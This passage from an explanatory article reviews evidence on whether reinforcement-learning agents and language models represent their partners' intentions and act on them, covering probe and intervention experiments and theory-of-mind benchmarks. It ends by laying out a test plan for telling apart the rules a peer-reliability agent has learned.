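An intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, but by the long route. Changing the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer of the network the researchers altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random changes of similar size. Changing a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes. Such a precise change of plan is much stronger evidence than the fall in performance that Ostrow and colleagues found when they altered their network's memory of its opponent.

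A similar attempt with two agents was less successful. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post by a single researcher, describes a gridworld of nine by seven squares with three corridors, each leading to a goal. Each agent knew its own goal but not its partner's, and both lost reward if they collided. At the start of an episode, a linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted the partner's choice of corridor about as well as guessing. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.34 at that point and had risen to 0.90 by the fifth step.

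The researcher then added the probe's direction for a different corridor to the agent's hidden state, to try to make the agent act as if its partner were heading there. The probabilities of the agent's next actions shifted slightly, but its route did not change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random change.

The researcher's explanation is that the policy may not use the direction that best predicts the partner's goal. If the network spreads this information over many numbers, a probe can find a combination of them that predicts the goal well but has little influence on the agent's next action. Another possibility is that the agent had little use for the information. It already knew which goal it had to reach, so a belief about where its partner was going might affect when it entered a corridor but seldom which one it chose. Injecting a different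 belief would then seldom redirect it.

Several differences from the Sokoban study could also matter. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's representation of its own next moves, which is much closer to its actions than a partner's destination is. They also read and changed separate information for each square of the board, whereas the gridworld researcher looked for a single fact, the partner's choice of corridor. Finally, Bush and colleagues repeated part of the change at every step. Without repetition, an agent that can see its partner may quickly correct a false belief about where the partner is going.

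The probe's high score needs a similar check. On such a small grid, the partner may already be in or near its corridor by the fifth step, so the score could simply reflect the partner's position. A probe trained on the raw observations, like the one Bush and colleagues used, would show how much of the score depends on the network's own processing.

The two agents in the gridworld also shared the same weights. The researcher calls this a massive confound because what looks like an inference about the partner may be a by-product of the shared network. The weights can't contain the partner's goal, which changes from one episode to the next, so the agent must have learned it during the episode. But it may be able to do this only with partners that move exactly as it does. Training the two agents separately and testing each with unfamiliar partners would settle this.

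The researcher also tried the method on a ready-made Overcooked agent, adding a direction associated with dishes to its memory. The team's score dropped by 20 points. However, the agent's memory was not laid out like the kitchen, so the researcher could not specify which dish the added direction referred to or who was holding it. The drop could mean that the agent used the information about dishes, or only that the change disrupted its play.

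### Predicting a peer and adapting to it

Language models can be asked about their peers directly, but their answers often don't match their own behaviour. The position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. The researchers measure functional theory of mind by regret, which here means the reward a model loses compared with the best response to its partner.

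In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, so one reply would always win. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score, and random play has a regret of 1 per round. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 97 per cent of the time, but its regret was 0.97. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have cut this to 0.05. A simple learner that kept counts of what had happened had a regret of 0.08.

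Poor prediction can't explain this result. A later model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and gives another example. In a game where two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred outcome, GPT-4 could describe this strategy when asked but did not play it.

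A model can also play well without reliably predicting its opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained to reason at length. Its regret against the repetitive opponent was only 0.07, but it predicted that opponent's move correctly 64 per cent of the time. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, its regret rose to 0.91. Playing well against one simple opponent therefore did not mean that the model could adapt more generally.

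These were fairly old or small models. For *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, in a simulated house. Agents had to move objects and open or close furniture, but each could enter only some rooms, knew things the others didn't, and could send only a few messages. Before including a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when they all had the same information. After each episode, they asked the agents what their partners knew.

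On the harder set of tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models answered 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one failure, only one agent knew which cabinet to use, and it told its partners after they had put the object on the wrong one and run out of messages.

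Comparing zero with 45 per cent exaggerates the gap, because the first figure requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. In single attempts, the models completed about 5 per cent of the hard tasks. A task also requires many correct decisions, whereas a question requires one answer. An agent that made each of ten necessary decisions correctly 75 per cent of the time would complete 0.75^10, or 6 per cent, of its tasks. The researchers also created the hard set by giving the task generator examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed. Two of those models were among the seven tested, which makes low scores for action more likely.

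On the standard set, the gap was not consistent. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5 per cent of these tasks in single attempts but answered only 27.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly, and three other models also did better at the tasks than at the questions. *EnactToM* is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, but not that models always know more than they use. *ToMAS* (2026), a smaller benchmark built from the failures of groups of language models, adds that some coordination failures come from the communication protocol or the tools rather than from beliefs.

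The distinction also applies to agents that can't talk. Reading a peer's reliability from an agent's memory with a probe provides evidence similar to a correct answer in words, and the agent may still fail to act on that information. Riemer and colleagues also note that an agent can adapt perfectly without any explicit model of its partner. In the box task, the last-outcome rule adapts to each new peer while storing almost nothing about it. Evidence for a reliability belief therefore has to show both that the agent has an estimate of the peer's reliability and that the agent uses it to make choices.

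### A test plan for the box task

The following plan uses a version of the box task in which several simple rules work well. Each episode has a red peer and a blue peer, with the colours assigned at random. The peers take turns in blocks of ten rounds, in the order red, blue, red, blue, and both boxes open after every round. Each peer is equally likely to be reliable (right 90 per cent of the time) or unreliable (right 10 per cent of the time). Nine in ten reliable peers wear a hat, compared with one in ten unreliable peers.

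The intended policy is to judge each peer by its own record. A hat is as informative as one round, because reliable peers are nine times as likely as unreliable ones to wear a hat. The agent should start each peer's tally at +1 if it has a hat and −1 if it doesn't. It should then add 1 for every right choice the peer makes and subtract 1 for every wrong one. If the tally is positive, the agent should follow the peer, and if it is negative, it should take the other box. At zero it can guess.

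Three cheaper rules come close to this in training:

- **Hat:** follow peers with hats and do the opposite with the others.
- **Last choice:** go by the hat the first time, and afterwards by whether that peer's previous choice was right.
- **Recent rounds:** follow if most of the last three choices were right, whoever made them.

The table shows how often each policy finds the food in training and what it does in three test cases.

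| | Intended | Hat | Last choice | Recent rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food found in training | 88.9% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 80.9% |
| Case 1: a peer with a hat is wrong in its first four rounds | Opposite | Follow | Opposite | Opposite |
| Case 2: a peer with a hat is right five times, then wrong once | Follow | Follow | Opposite | Follow |
| Case 3: red has a hat and is right ten times, blue has none and is wrong ten times, then red returns | Follow | Follow | Follow | Opposite |

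In each case, only one of the three shortcut rules leads to a different choice from the intended policy, so a wrong choice suggests which rule the agent uses. The score alone would not show this, because an agent that finds the food 82 per cent of the time could be using either of the first two rules, and one that finds it 85 per cent of the time could be using a mixture.

The experimenter freezes the agent's weights, scripts the peers' choices to produce each record, and notes only the agent's next choice. With 200 episodes of each case, the measured rate at which the agent follows the peer will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. If the measured rate is 70 per cent in case 1, for example, the hat probably still influences the agent too much, even though the agent sometimes uses the record.

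An agent that passes all three cases combines evidence from several rounds and tracks the two peers separately. It could still be using another simple rule, such as a separate four-state counter for each peer.

The next test is a new decision that uses only familiar actions. Both peers wear hats. Red has been right in eight rounds out of ten but wrong in the latest, and blue has been wrong in eight out of ten but right in the latest. They now appear together for the first time and walk to different boxes. An agent with a separate reliability estimate for each peer should choose red's box. The last-choice rule predicts blue's, and the other two rules do not distinguish between the boxes. Success is more informative than failure here, because the agent may also fail because it has never seen two peers at once.

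The experimenter can then train a probe to read red's tally from the agent's hidden state while blue is present. They should test the probe on records left out of its training, and compare it with a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The probe should also distinguish between records that have the same hat and the same last outcome, since otherwise it may be reading only the hat or the last outcome.

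The last step is to change red's stored tally from +5 to −5 during blue's first block. If the agent uses this estimate, it should treat blue as before but take the opposite box from red as soon as red returns. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, the probe may have found the wrong direction, as in the corridor gridworld. If the agent plays badly with both peers, the change has probably just damaged its memory. If it starts to oppose blue as well, the change has probably altered a general tendency to follow rather than a belief about red.
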